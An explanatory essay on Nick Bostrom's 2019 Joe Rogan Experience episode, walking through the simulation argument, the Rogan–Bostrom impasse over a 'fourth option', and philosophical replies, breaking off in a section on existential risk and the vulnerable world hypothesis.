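# Nick Bostrom on the Joe Rogan Experience in 2019 and the dispute over the simulation argument

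## What is the simulation argument, and why was Bostrom explaining it to Joe Rogan?

Episode 1350 of *The Joe Rogan Experience* is a conversation between its host, the American comedian and fight commentator Joe Rogan, and Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford. About half of it is about Bostrom's simulation argument, which addresses whether we live inside a computer. Bostrom (2025), in *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, dates the episode 12 September 2019 and says that half starts at about 1:17:00, so the episode must run about two and a half hours. Rogan may have recorded it a little earlier. He had stopped live-streaming ordinary episodes that April, and by the end of the year, according to the fan site JRE Library, he was recording several conversations in a day and releasing them over the week.

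Since 2005, Bostrom had directed Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, a research group on humanity's long-term prospects. His *Home page* (2021) lists a background in theoretical physics, computational neuroscience and logic as well as philosophy. His book *Superintelligence* (2014), about machines that far exceed humans in nearly all cognitive tasks, was a New York Times bestseller.

Few philosophers speak to an audience as large as Rogan's. Rogan claimed about 190 million downloads a month, and Nieman Lab (2020) repeated the figure but warned that the actual numbers are hard to determine. Downloads also overstate the number of listeners, because someone who downloads every episode is counted many times. But the YouTube recordings typically drew well over a million views each, and Tom Webster of Edison Research told Forbes, in a remark that InsideHook reprinted, that Rogan ranked first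 in the United States for reach. Many of his listeners had probably heard some version of the simulation argument already, because Elon Musk had given one on the same show a year earlier.

### Musk's version

Musk, who runs SpaceX and Tesla, appeared on the show on 7 September 2018. Fortune's *Weed, Flamethrowers, and AI* (2018) described a two-and-a-half-hour conversation during which he sipped whiskey and smoked marijuana. When Rogan asked whether he entertained the idea that all this was a simulation, Musk called the argument for it quite strong and gave it in under a minute. In The Singju Post's transcript, he starts with the age of the universe, 13.8 billion years, and the age of civilization, perhaps 7,000 or 8,000 years counting from the first writing. He then argues that if technology improves at any rate at all, even a tenth of a percent, for a million years, either games will become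 indistinguishable from reality or civilization will end. He concludes, "Therefore, we are most likely in a simulation."

Musk's argument is much shorter than Bostrom's, and worse. He kept one alternative to our being in a simulation, that civilization ends, but dropped another, that advanced civilizations survive and don't make simulations of this kind. He also went from "such games will exist" to "we are probably in one" with no step in between. His conclusion was what reached the public. Space.com's 2018 headline was *We're Probably Living in a Simulation, Elon Musk Says*. He had put the chance that we are not in a simulation at "one in billions" at an earlier tech conference in California, according to a news report titled *Elon Musk*.

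Rogan wasn't satisfied and answered, "Or we're on our way to one, right?" He meant that simulations might be inevitable one day but not exist yet. Musk granted that we could be in base reality, the level that nobody simulates. When Rogan repeated that we might just be early, the reply in Sonix's transcript, *Joe Rogan Experience #1169*, is "Yes, it is", meaning that this was possible too. The conversation moved on, but Rogan came back to the point some minutes later, and this time Musk said that the notion of "where" one is was flawed. Rogan had now tried his objection twice, and nobody had given him a reason to drop it by the time he met Bostrom a year later, when it became the "fourth option".

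### Three propositions

Bostrom had been describing a rough form of the idea to colleagues over coffee at conferences for a couple of years, and they would call it kind of interesting and change the subject. According to his FAQ, he saw how to make it rigorous one evening while walking to the gym at Yale, where he was a lecturer, and wrote it up after his workout. The *Philosophical Quarterly* published the paper, "Are You Living in a Computer Simulation?", in 2003.

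Two terms come first. Technological maturity is the stage at which a civilization has developed nearly all the technologies that physics allows (the 2003 paper says "posthuman"). An ancestor simulation is a computer simulation of people like the simulators' own forebears, detailed enough for the simulated people to be conscious. Bostrom argues that at least one of these propositions is true:

1. Almost no civilizations at our stage of development reach technological maturity.
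2. Almost no technologically mature civilizations run ancestor simulations.
3. We almost certainly live in a computer simulation.

The simulation argument is the case that at least one of the three propositions is true, while the simulation hypothesis is proposition 3 alone. People often confuse the two, and Musk's version makes that easy to do. But a person can consistently accept the argument and reject the hypothesis, for example by believing that nearly every civilization destroys itself.

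Bostrom means the simulation hypothesis literally, as the claim that an advanced civilization built computers that produce our experience. In *Nick Bostrom*, a March 2020 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, he distinguished this from the looser idea that the universe is in some sense an information-processing system. He also distinguishes his argument from the old sceptical puzzles in which a demon deceives you or your brain floats in a vat. Those puzzles start from doubt and challenge you to remove it, whereas Bostrom starts by trusting scientific findings about the world, including those about the limits of computers, and tries to show that anyone who does so must accept one of the three propositions.

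Bostrom says that if you think there is a significant chance that our descendants will one day run ancestor simulations, you are wrong unless you are living in a simulation now. His argument therefore rules out a significant chance of such simulations in the future if we are not in one already, which is close to what Rogan had suggested to Musk.

### What the argument takes for granted

The simulation argument assumes that consciousness can run on a computer. If only living brains can have experiences, then simulated people have none, and you can tell you aren't one because you have experiences. Many philosophers of mind accept this assumption, but Bostrom doesn't try to prove it. Barry Dainton has argued that we may well be living simulated lives even if the assumption is false. Bostrom's web page on the debate, *The Simulation Argument*, lists Dainton's paper among the attempts to broaden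 the argument.

It also needs mature civilizations to have enough computing power to run ancestor simulations in great numbers. Bostrom says they wouldn't have to simulate a whole universe, which critics often call impossible and he agrees may well be infeasible. The simulators only have to make the world look real to the people inside it, so they can leave out most of what is very small or very far away and fill in details when somebody looks. Video games already draw only what the player can see. On his view, critics who calculate the resources needed for a complete simulation, as the astrophysicist Franco Vazza did in 2025, are calculating the wrong thing. Bostrom also doesn't think that simulations inside simulations would increase the computing power needed without limit, because the simulators could step in before their creatures used too much.

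The argument may seem circular because it estimates future computing power from physics as we observe it, and if we are in a simulation, our observations may tell us nothing about the computers outside. Bostrom answers that at least one of the propositions holds either way. If we are in a simulation, proposition 3 is true. If we aren't, we can take our physics at face value, and the estimate stands. This seems logically sound to me, though the estimate is still as open to error as any other forecast about technology.

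### Counting people

The core of the 2003 paper is a short piece of arithmetic. Let f be the share of civilizations that reach technological maturity, and N the average number of ancestor simulations that each of those runs. Say that a typical civilization has H people before it matures. An ancestor simulation replays that history, so it holds about H people as well. For each civilization, then, there are H people in its original history (the unsimulated past) and, on average, f × N × H people in simulations. The simulated share of everybody is

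fNH / (fNH + H) = fN / (fN + 1)

and H has dropped out.

Nearly everyone with experiences like ours could be simulated even if most civilizations fail to reach maturity. If only one in a hundred does, so f = 0.01, and each of those runs 100,000 ancestor simulations, then fN is 1,000 and the simulated share is 1,000/1,001, or about 99.9 percent.

For only one person in a hundred to be simulated, f has to fall to about one in ten million if N stays at 100,000. This is proposition 1, that almost no civilization reaches maturity. If f stays at 0.01 instead, N has to fall to about one simulation per mature civilization. With computers of the size Bostrom has in mind, a civilization that took any interest in its ancestors could run millions. If the interested ones ran ten million each, an average of one would mean that only one mature civilization in ten million was interested, which is proposition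 2. Ordinary pessimism about survival, or an ordinary lack of interest in history, wouldn't make the share of simulated people that small. If neither f nor N is tiny, the share is close to one.

The arithmetic relies on two assumptions. H cancels only if civilizations that go on to run simulations had about as many people beforehand as civilizations that don't. In 2011 Bostrom and Marcin Kulczycki reported a flaw in the original argument and offered two fixes, and Bostrom says either one preserves the conclusion. The arithmetic also assumes that the number of people is finite. If the universe holds infinitely many simulated and unsimulated people, there is no ratio between them to calculate. Bostrom deliberately set this case aside in the 2003 paper. He later suggested using densities, which means calculating the share of people who are simulated within a sphere around some point and finding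 the value that share approaches as the sphere grows.

### From most people to you

The claim that almost all people with experiences like ours live in simulations is about a population, and concluding that you live in one takes a further step. The wording of the 2003 propositions does not distinguish the two claims. Bostrom (2009) separates them in *The Simulation Argument*, a reply to the philosopher Anthony Brueckner. Proposition 3 there is only that almost all people with our sorts of experiences live in computer simulations, and a separate claim is that, if so, you should be very confident that you do too.

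What licenses the move is the bland indifference principle. If nothing in your evidence tells you whether you are in a simulation, your credence that you are (your degree of belief, from 0 to 1) should equal the fraction of people with experiences like yours who are. In symbols, with x for that fraction:

credence(I am in a simulation, given that the fraction is x) = x

If you knew that the fraction was 1,000/1,001, you should be 99.9 percent sure that you are simulated. The principle is "bland" because it requires little. You treat yourself as a random pick only from those beings whose experiences give them no way of telling which group they belong to, not from all conscious beings. Bostrom defended the principle briefly in the paper. Brian Weatherson, another philosopher, accepts the argument up to this step but rejects the step itself.

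The condition about evidence matters because some people may have evidence that others lack. Bostrom's FAQ includes the question "What if one is Elon Musk?", which he admits is not frequently asked. Simulators might care more about world-historical figures than about ordinary people, and might run partial simulations in which only the key individuals are conscious. A very famous person would then have an extra reason to suspect they are in a simulation, though Bostrom calls the epistemology here murky.

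For everybody else, the principle turns a known fraction into a credence, but nobody knows the fraction, so you have to average over the possibilities. Someone who gives one chance in three to a world where nearly everyone like us is in a simulation, and two in three to worlds where hardly anyone is, should have a credence of about one third that they are in a simulation. That is far from "one in billions" against, and someone who holds it can still accept the simulation argument.

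Bostrom gives the simulation hypothesis a "substantial probability" but declines to name a number, partly because a number would suggest more precision than he has. He sees no very strong evidence for or against any of the three propositions, so he spreads his credence over all of them. New evidence could shift it. For example, if humanity came close to technological maturity with no great peril in sight, proposition 1 would become less likely and the other two more likely. Bostrom says people who hear the argument often accept it at once and say it is obvious which proposition is true, but they disagree about which one. He thinks many, if not all, of them are overconfident.

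## Where did the conversation get stuck, and how did listeners react?

The most detailed written account of the dispute between Rogan and Bostrom seems to be *Joe Rogan vs Nick Bostrum*, a blog post on StrikeEngine, a site that otherwise covers car videos, performance parts and insurance. The post appeared within six days of the episode. Its unnamed author misspells Bostrom's name throughout and gets some of the argument wrong, but links to four moments in the video and gives the time of a fifth. The post paraphrases much more than it quotes, so it is better evidence for the order of the exchange than for the words either man used.

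### Half an hour in circles

Bostrom and Rogan had been discussing the simulation argument for nearly 40 minutes when they got stuck, at 1:56:01. According to StrikeEngine, Bostrom set out his three propositions and dismissed as too unlikely the possibility that we could gain the ability to build simulations without being in one ourselves. Rogan thought that possibility described our situation perfectly well. He held that we aren't in a simulation today but could live in one in the future.

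The blogger says Rogan and Bostrom went back and forth for about ten minutes, but the blogger's own links span 31 minutes. At 2:07 Rogan asked what made Bostrom think that we are in a simulation now, and why he would even entertain the idea. Bostrom replied that he views the world in four dimensions, meaning that he looks at the whole of our civilization's history, including its future. At 2:11:43 he was still talking about the whole of time, saying, in the blogger's paraphrase, that over the lifetime of the universe the time without simulations is tiny compared with the time with them. The blogger complained that Bostrom gave "zero explanation" of why anyone should believe this.

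If Bostrom did compare stretches of time, it can't have helped, because his argument is about numbers of people, not years. A civilization might take 200,000 years to build its first ancestor simulation, run a million of them in the next century and then die out. Although nearly all of its history would have passed without simulations, nearly all the people with experiences like its members' would be simulated. The blogger may have garbled the point. When Bostrom discussed it in an interview six months later, he counted people.

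About a minute later, at 2:12:53, Bostrom took up Rogan's story and asked him to continue it by saying what happens in the future if we don't create a simulation and what happens if we do. The blogger thought Bostrom had finally understood Rogan's position, and that Rogan made a mistake by moving past the question too quickly. By then Rogan was getting frustrated.

The last link goes to 2:27:18, near the end of the episode, where Bostrom said that we are unlikely to create the universe's first simulation because there are probably so many extraterrestrial civilizations. He added that if we were first, it would be because one of his first two propositions had held for all the other civilizations.

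### The fourth option

Rogan's objection, put as carefully as possible, has three parts:

- Some civilization, perhaps ours, will one day run ancestor simulations in great numbers.
- Nobody has run one yet.
- So we are living in original history, before the first simulation.

Rogan could be right that we live before the first ancestor simulation. If anyone ever runs one, some people must have lived before it. Bostrom raises this objection in his FAQ, asking whether we could simply be in a very early generation. He answers "Indeed we could" before discussing how probable that is.

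The objection looks like a fourth possibility because it appears to contradict all three propositions. It supposes that some civilizations reach technological maturity (contrary to proposition 1), that they go on to run ancestor simulations (contrary to proposition 2), and that we aren't in one (contrary to proposition 3). Bostrom didn't overlook this combination. His argument is supposed to rule it out, or at least make it very improbable, and Rogan was entitled to ask how. Someone who hears the propositions as a list of "options", StrikeEngine's word, will naturally think that one is missing.

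Rogan's scenario is also closer to Bostrom's than it sounds. If our descendants run ancestor simulations in great numbers, almost everybody who ever has experiences like ours will be a simulated person living after us. In the 2009 wording, proposition 3 is only that almost all people with our sorts of experiences live in computer simulations. Rogan's scenario makes this true if "almost all people" includes people in the future, as it does when Bostrom counts. Rogan denies that he himself is one of the simulated people, and he and Bostrom could have disagreed about that even if they agreed about the whole future of civilization.

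### Two counts

Suppose that 100 billion people, roughly the number born so far, live before the first simulation, and that our descendants then run 1,000 simulations of that history. Just before the first one starts, the simulated share of everyone who has ever lived is zero. Over all time, it is 1,000/1,001, or about 99.9 percent. Both numbers are right, and the dispute is over which one you should use to judge whether you are simulated. Rogan used zero because he thought he knew that the first simulation was still to come. Bostrom thinks nobody with experiences like ours can know that, so he used 99.9 percent.

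Rogan couldn't tell from what he saw around him whether he was in original history or in a later simulation of it, because both would look the same. The best artificial worlds anyone had seen in 2019 were video games, which nobody would mistake for real life, and this made his confidence seem reasonable. But an ancestor simulation of 2019 would include the same video games. The people inside it would see that nobody had yet built a convincing simulation and wrongly conclude that they were living before the first one.

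This is why each man's answers kept missing the other's point. Rogan asked for evidence about the present. Such evidence could exist, and Bostrom's FAQ gives the example of a window popping up in front of you to announce that you are living in a computer simulation. But he doesn't claim to have seen anything of the kind, and he is very sceptical of people who report "glitches in the Matrix". He points out that hallucination, misremembering and fraud would produce such reports even in an unsimulated world, and that competent simulators could keep the people inside from noticing any anomalies. A direct answer to Rogan's question at 2:07 would have been that nothing we observe today looks like a sign of simulation, and that there is a different reason to take the idea seriously.

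Bostrom answered Rogan by appealing to the whole of time. Rogan had already granted that there might be any number of simulations in the future, so hearing more about the future probably sounded to him like evasion. In turn, Rogan's reply that the simulations aren't here yet didn't change Bostrom's count, which already included everyone who lives before the first simulation. Each could keep repeating a true statement without giving the other a reason to change his mind.

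Bostrom's question at 2:12:53 might have ended the impasse, because it started from Rogan's assumptions. If we are in original history now, we will either go on to create ancestor simulations or not. If we don't, and most civilizations are like us in this respect, then proposition 1 or proposition 2 is true and Rogan has no fourth option. If we do create them in large numbers, a great many people will have the same sorts of experiences as Rogan and the same reasons for thinking that they came first, and almost all of them will be mistaken. Rogan would then have had to explain why he wasn't one of them. It's understandable that he didn't take up the question, since he was talking about the present and Bostrom again seemed to be asking about the future.

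### The step that went missing

Six months later, Lex Fridman interviewed Bostrom and said that he and Rogan "got stuck a little bit". Fridman asked why it should follow, if somebody eventually creates a simulation, that we are in one now. In AI Podcast Clips' *Nick Bostrom on the Joe Rogan Podcast Conversation About the Simulation*, Bostrom answers that the inference has two steps. Accepting the third alternative first leads to a claim about the world as a whole, that by the end of time there will have been more simulated people with our kinds of experiences than unsimulated ones. Concluding that this person, right now, is in a simulation takes "an extra step".

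He calls the second claim indexical. An indexical is a word such as "I", "here" or "now", whose reference depends on who says it, where and when. You could know every fact about how many people are simulated and when they live, and still not know which person you are. The bland indifference principle lets you infer the second kind of claim from the first.

Rogan objects only to this step in the argument. The blogger StrikeEngine reports the three propositions, the four dimensions and the comparison of stretches of time, but not the question of which person, among all those with such experiences, one should take oneself to be. Bostrom may well have raised it on air and the blogger may have missed it. It is easy to miss because "most people like you will be simulated" and "you are probably simulated" sound like the same claim. A listener who doesn't notice the step from the first to the second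 will hear Bostrom insisting on a conclusion and Rogan refusing to accept it, with no argument in between.

Bostrom's remark about extraterrestrials came closer to answering what Rogan meant to ask, since it gave a reason to doubt that the first simulation is still to come. He mentioned to Fridman that life might take a billion years longer to reach bacteria or monkeys on one planet than on another, so civilizations could start running simulations in quite different cosmic epochs, and some might have started long before humans existed. But the remark about extraterrestrials came 20 minutes after Rogan's question, and it wouldn't have been enough without the missing step. Rogan could have accepted that aliens are running simulations now and still have said that he wasn't in one. He could also have asked why aliens who simulate their own ancestors would end up with people who resemble our ancestors.

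### What listeners made of it

The blogger at StrikeEngine took Rogan's side, at least about the conversation, saying that Rogan had asked "a simple question" and Bostrom had gone off on higher-level tangents instead of answering it. The blogger also faults Bostrom for being unable to repeat Rogan's position back to him. That criticism seems fair if the time marks are right, because in the blogger's reading, Bostrom took nearly 17 minutes from the start of the dispute to understand what Rogan was saying. A year earlier, Musk had quickly granted Rogan the same possibility, although he didn't pursue it.

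The blogger is a poor guide to the argument itself. The blogger calls the whole dispute "a storm in a teacup", reasoning that Rogan was defending the second proposition, Bostrom was defending the third, and both were correct. But the second proposition is that almost no mature civilization runs ancestor simulations, and Rogan was happy to suppose that we would run them one day. Bostrom's argument also doesn't conclude that the third proposition is true. The blogger then says Bostrom should have answered that we are putting so much into virtual reality that we are bound to perfect it one day, so we must already be in a simulation. This is more or less what Musk had said, and it leaves out the same extra step. The blogger liked the show and cared enough to go back through the video and note the times, but still missed the one piece of reasoning that the dispute was about, so Rogan was evidently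 not the only person who didn't follow Bostrom's explanation.

Other listeners blamed Rogan. Commenters on the show's YouTube channel were "ripping into Joe", according to the same post. This is thin evidence, because the blogger quotes none of the comments and doesn't say how many there were or whether people were mocking Rogan for misunderstanding the argument, for being stubborn or for something else. People who comment on a video in its first week are also a small and unusual part of an audience the size of Rogan's. Some of his viewers made fun of him, but we can't tell from this whether most of them thought he had lost the argument.

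Rogan deserved only some of the mockery. He passed over the most useful question Bostrom asked him, and he seems to have kept restating his position when he could have asked what was wrong with it. But he got stuck at a substantive step in the argument, one that Brian Weatherson, who knows probability theory well, also refuses to accept. Rogan didn't necessarily have Weatherson's reasons, but a person can balk at that step without having made a mistake in the arithmetic.

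The dispute came up again the following March, when Bostrom was interviewed on the Lex Fridman Podcast. The episode outline includes a chapter of about four minutes called "Elaborating on Joe Rogan conversation", and the separate clip has Rogan's name in its title. Fridman didn't take sides. He had Bostrom go through the inference from the beginning and, after hearing the indifference principle, asked whether it was as intuitive as it sounded and where the holes were.

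## Does Rogan's objection defeat the argument?

Bostrom grants that we might be living before the first simulation, but he thinks this is very unlikely if there will be a great many simulations. In the example of 100 billion original people and 1,000 simulations of their history, if everyone guesses that they came first, 100 billion people are right and 100 trillion are wrong. If everyone guesses that they are simulated, the numbers are reversed. Bostrom makes the same point with a bet in *Are You Living in a Computer Simulation?* (2003). If people know that almost everyone is simulated and they all bet that they are simulated, almost all of them will win.

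The tally is correct, but Rogan should base his belief on it only if he is in the same position as everybody else who is guessing. Nearly everyone who guesses "I've won the lottery" is wrong, but this shouldn't worry a winner who has watched the draw. Bostrom answers that Rogan has no such evidence, because nobody, simulated or not, can tell which generation they are in. The main dispute is over whether Bostrom is right about that.

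### Why the share should guide your credence

In the clip from AI Podcast Clips, Bostrom defends the indifference principle to Fridman with a limiting case. If everybody with your experiences is simulated, you can deduce that you are too, without using probabilities. As the simulated share rises from 90 percent to 99 to 99.9, your credence that you are simulated should approach certainty. It would be odd if a single unsimulated person lowered it from certainty to 50 percent.

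Continuity supports less than the full principle. Someone who set their credence to the share raised to the thousandth power would also approach certainty smoothly, but at a share of 99.9 percent they would be only about 37 percent confident. Nobody has a reason to adopt that rule, but it satisfies continuity.

The 2003 paper has a better example. Suppose that some percentage of people carry a certain sequence in their "junk" DNA, that it has no noticeable effects, and that nobody has tested yours. Your credence that you carry it should equal that percentage. People's lives differ, but this doesn't matter because none of the differences depend on the sequence.

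Rogan could answer that, in his case, the sequence only appears in people born after 2100, so he would know he doesn't have it, however many carriers there will eventually be. Bostrom would have to reply that these later carriers have birth certificates from the 1960s and calendars that read 2019. Rogan's calendar reads the same, so he can't use the date to tell whether he is one of them.

Bostrom isn't asking Rogan to ignore anything he knows about his place in history, although the doomsday argument, which the physicist Brandon Carter discovered and the philosopher John Leslie developed, does require something like that. Suppose you think there is a 5 percent chance that only 200 billion humans will ever live and a 95 percent chance that 200 trillion will. About 100 billion people were born before you. If you count yourself as a random pick from all humans who will ever live, a birth rank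 like yours is 1,000 times as likely if the total is 200 billion, so the probability of that smaller total rises from 5 percent to about 98 percent.

Bostrom told Fridman that he finds the doomsday argument inconclusive. It requires you to reason as if you were picked at random from all humans, past and future, even though you know roughly where you fall in the birth order. The bland indifference principle doesn't require this, so you can reject the doomsday argument and still accept the simulation argument.

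### What Rogan may have meant

Rogan may have meant only that we could be living before anyone has made such simulations. In that case he and Bostrom agree. If there will be 1,000 simulations for each original history, the chance that we are in an original history is 1 in 1,001.

He could also have meant that nobody will ever run such simulations, which falls under proposition 1 or proposition 2 and so isn't a fourth option. Harris's *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered*, in the journal *Analysis*, gives a reason to believe proposition 2. A mature civilization can't be sure that it isn't simulated itself. If it creates conscious people who go on to create their own simulations, the computers at the bottom have to run every simulation above them, and they will eventually run out of capacity. Simulators at a lower level might also protect themselves by shutting down any world that starts simulating.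 Harris thinks that a civilization careful enough to have survived that long would see the danger and refrain from running such simulations.

Harris's reasoning is unlikely to deter nearly everyone from running simulations. Bostrom estimated in 2003 that simulating the entire mental history of humankind would take 10³³ to 10³⁶ operations, and that a computer with the mass of a large planet could perform about 10⁴² per second. Even at the high estimate, one such computer could simulate a million of these histories per second. Bostrom also suggests that simulators could intervene before there were too many levels of nested simulations. And if every civilization accepted Harris's reasoning, none would run simulations, so all of them would be unsimulated and have nothing to fear. Harris acknowledges a related instability, which he credits to the philosopher Preston Greene. Rogan can't use this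 defense anyway, since he supposed that the simulations would come.

Rogan seems to have meant that we know we are in original history. To know that, he needs evidence that a simulated Rogan would lack. The absence of convincing simulations in 2019 isn't such evidence, because a simulated Rogan would observe the same absence. But there is a better version of this thought.

### The simulations our own descendants will run

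If our descendants run ancestor simulations, they will run them in our future, on computers that nobody has built yet. The objection is that we therefore aren't in those simulations, so their number shouldn't affect how likely we are to be simulated. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz makes this complaint in *Are we living in a computer simulation?*: "But I know that I'm not in the future!" He adds that the information that makes future simulations likely includes the fact that there are none now, which contradicts the argument's conclusion. Jonathan Birch, in *On the Simulation Argument and Selective Skepticism*, calls this kind of fault selective skepticism, because the argument requires us to trust what we have learned about computers while doubting what we have learned about our own position.

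One reply is that members of every simulated civilization could raise the same objection. They also know that they aren't in the simulations their own descendants will run, yet somebody else is simulating them, so this knowledge doesn't distinguish simulated civilizations from unsimulated ones. Bostrom's reply on the show was that ours is unlikely to be the first civilization to develop such simulations.

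Both replies are reasonable, but both rely on other civilizations, or on a level of reality above ours that resembles ours. The bland indifference principle doesn't establish that either exists. It also applies only when you don't know which person you are, and you do know if you begin with a description of the world that puts you at the start and all the simulations later.

A better version of the argument compares how likely whole worlds are before considering what anyone in them sees. Suppose the original Rogan's mug is red, there will be exactly one simulation of 2019, and no record of the mug survives, so the simulated Rogan gets a blue one. A Rogan who sees a red mug still can't conclude that he is the original. The reverse arrangement, with a blue original mug and a red simulated one, was equally likely at the start, because nothing about red mugs makes them likelier in original histories.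 Each arrangement contains one Rogan looking at a red mug, so what he sees gives him no reason to prefer either.

With 1,000 simulations, the red mug belongs to the original history in one arrangement and to one of the simulations in the other 1,000. Rogan can't give the first arrangement more than 1/1,001 of his credence. He can still put most of his credence in there being no simulations. But he has to give up the fourth option, in which the future is full of simulations and we live before all of them.

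This version depends on what you thought likely at the start. Rogan could say that a red mug is ten times likelier to turn up in the original history than in any given simulation, but with 1,000 simulations the odds would still be a hundred to one that he is in a simulation. This is uncomfortable, because if large numbers could always outweigh evidence, a far-fetched story about a civilization that simulates trillions of worlds like ours would outweigh almost any evidence that simulations are impossible. Defenders can avoid this by comparing only worlds with equal numbers of people, like the two worlds with the mugs, but then they have to justify the restriction.

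### From a small chance to ten to one

The philosopher Teruji Thomas (2024), in *Simulation Expectation*, answers the complaint differently and concludes that we are much more likely to be simulated than not, a stronger claim than Bostrom's. He begins by assuming that we aren't simulated. Our science would then describe the ground level of reality, and we could use it to forecast how many simulations our descendants will run. He counts only people living on minor variants of 21st-century Earth.

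Thomas doesn't need simulations to be probable. He needs the expected ratio of simulated to unsimulated people to be high. In his example, if you are unsimulated, there is a 90 percent chance that there are no simulated people and a 10 percent chance that there are 100 for every unsimulated one. The expected ratio is

0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 100 = 10

and he proves that the odds that you are simulated are then at least ten to one. Give one unit of credence to being an original person in the world with simulations. Being in the world without them gets nine units, because of the 90 and 10 percent. Being simulated gets 100 units, because of the indifference principle. That makes 100 units against ten.

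The result depends on treating the 90 and 10 percent as probabilities that assume you are unsimulated. You could instead assign them to the world as a whole, before asking who you are in it, and then divide the 10 percent among everyone in the world that contains simulations.

| Possibility | 90/10 applies if you are unsimulated (Thomas) | 90/10 applies to the world as a whole |
|---|---|---|
| No simulations | 8.2% | 90% |
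| Simulations, and you are original | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| Simulations, and you are simulated | 90.9% | 9.9% |

The same forecast about technology can therefore give you a credence of about 91 percent or about 10 percent that you are simulated. Thomas can say that the forecast is trustworthy only if we are unsimulated, which is why he starts there. But someone who has just learned that original people are very rare in worlds full of simulations could reasonably lower the 10 percent first. The indifference principle doesn't settle which to do.

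Thomas also disagrees with Bostrom's claim that if we ever run the first simulations we know of, we should be confident that we are simulated. Thomas points out that most simulated worlds probably contain no simulations. If the ground-level world ran 100 simulations, each of those ran 100 more, and the process stopped there, 99 percent of all worlds would contain none. Finding simulations in your own world could then be evidence that it is near ground level, and perhaps at it.

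### Evidence that a simulated person would lack

Weatherson (2003) gives Rogan's objection more support in *Are You a Sim?*. He imagines a perfectly rational woman called Rat, who spent last night listening to bootleg recordings, watching baseball, drinking vodka and stubbing her toe. She is nearly certain that nobody else has had exactly that evening. Weatherson then defines "sumans" as unsimulated people who had that evening and simulated people who didn't.

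Almost nobody had that evening, so nearly all simulated people are sumans. If more than 90 percent of people are simulated, more than 85 percent are sumans. Rat doesn't know whether she is simulated or whether she is a suman. If she matches her credence to both percentages, she has to be at least 75 percent sure that she is both. But simulated sumans are, by definition, people who didn't have that evening, so she would have to doubt what she knows she did last night.

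Bostrom's principle excludes cases where you have relevant information, so the obvious response is that Rat's evening is relevant to whether she is a suman but not to whether she is simulated. Weatherson asks what entitles Bostrom to say that her evidence is irrelevant to whether she is simulated, since having no reason to think it's relevant isn't a reason to think it's irrelevant.

Even if everything would feel the same in a simulation, your evidence may include more than how things feel. Some philosophers hold that seeing a dagger gives you different evidence from hallucinating one, even if you can't tell the difference. W. V. O. Quine held that our evidence consists of the stimulation of our sense organs, and a simulated person may have no sense organs. If either view is right, an unsimulated Rogan has the evidence he needs, although he can't prove it to anyone. Weatherson concludes that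 you may be very confident that you are human even while knowing that most humanlike beings are simulated, though he doesn't say that you must be.

Thomas reports the main idea of Bostrom's 2005 reply. If nearly everyone is simulated, illusions are everywhere, and people who know this can't simply trust appearances. Similarly, if you know that 999 of every 1,000 banknotes in your town are perfect forgeries, you don't know that the note in your hand is genuine, even if it is. This reply works well against Rogan, who had granted that there might be any number of simulations.

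The philosopher David Chalmers argues that people in a sufficiently detailed simulation do have eyes, because "eyes" in their language refers to whatever they see with. If so, you can't infer from having eyes whether you are simulated. Thomas calls this the most interesting philosophical objection to his argument and answers it only tentatively. He finds the point harder to extend to distant parts of the universe, which simulators would probably leave out. An unsimulated astronomer may know that space is vast and mostly lifeless, while a simulated one would believe it falsely.

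Weatherson (2005), in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, objects more generally that indifference principles usually rest on confusing uncertainty with risk. You face a risk when you know the odds, as with a fair die, and uncertainty when you don't. On this view, Rogan could decline to assign a precise probability to being simulated, but that wouldn't by itself justify confidence that he came first.

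Schwarz does think that confidence is justified, at least moderately. He says simulation scenarios are improbable before we look at any evidence, just as it's improbable that everything will turn into plum jam tomorrow, although nothing we have observed rules that out. Even if Chalmers is right that simulated tables are real tables, a simulation adds an unobserved layer of reality that we don't need. Schwarz also thinks our evidence favors the ordinary view, because most programs that generate experiences would generate poorer and more chaotic ones than ours.

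The claim about evidence doesn't help Rogan, because the simulators he imagines try to make their worlds convincing. The claim about starting probabilities would help him if it holds even in a world where simulated people greatly outnumber unsimulated ones. Schwarz says it does, and rejects indifference for that reason. He admits that this begs the question against people who believe we are simulated, and thinks we shouldn't try to argue with a sceptic on the sceptic's own terms. That won't persuade someone who already doubts that our experience can be trusted this far.

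### What Rogan can keep

Rogan was right that "our descendants will run simulations" doesn't by itself make it likely that we are in one. To reach that conclusion, Bostrom needs an assumption about how probable different worlds are before considering any evidence, and the principle in his 2003 paper doesn't include one. Given a plausible assumption of that kind, though, Rogan can't both expect a great many simulations and be confident that we come before all of them. He could reject indifference altogether, as Schwarz does, but he doesn't argue for that in StrikeEngine's account.

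Rogan can still believe that we aren't simulated if he gives up the view he suggested to Musk, that we are on our way to creating simulated people. Suppose he is 90 percent sure that this is original history, which leaves at most 10 percent for being simulated. If simulated people would outnumber original ones by 1,000 to one, his credence that we are original and that those simulations are still to come can't be more than a thousandth of that 10 percent, or 0.01 percent. Greater confidence that we aren't simulated would lower that limit further.

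## What was said about AI and existential risk, and what did the show do for Bostrom's public image?

Rogan could give up his future full of simulations by supposing that civilizations like ours nearly always destroy themselves first. That is proposition 1, and Bostrom had spent much of his career studying the risks that could make it true. He and Rogan talked for about 77 minutes before they turned to the simulation argument. Superintelligence and dangerous inventions very likely came up in that time, since Bostrom was best known for writing about them, but it is unclear what he said. The blogger at StrikeEngine gives times only for the later dispute, and nobody seems to have published an account of the earlier part that is detailed enough to rely on.

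Other sources record Bostrom's views at the time. At the TED conference earlier in 2019, an interviewer asked him to explain a paper he was about to publish, and he used the image of an urn full of balls, according to the transcript on Amara, a subtitling site. The paper, *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, came out in the November 2019 issue of the journal *Global Policy*. It shows what he thought that autumn, but not how much of it he told Rogan.

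### The urn of inventions

Bostrom compares inventing things to pulling balls out of an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and the rest have been some shade of gray. A black ball would be a technology that, by default, destroys the civilization that invents it. He thinks we have avoided drawing one by luck rather than care, and we can't put a ball back once it is drawn.

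Bostrom's main example is a world in which nuclear weapons are easy to make. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard read that Ernest Rutherford had dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". Annoyed, Szilard went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very hard to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a bomb had needed only a battery, a piece of metal and some glass.

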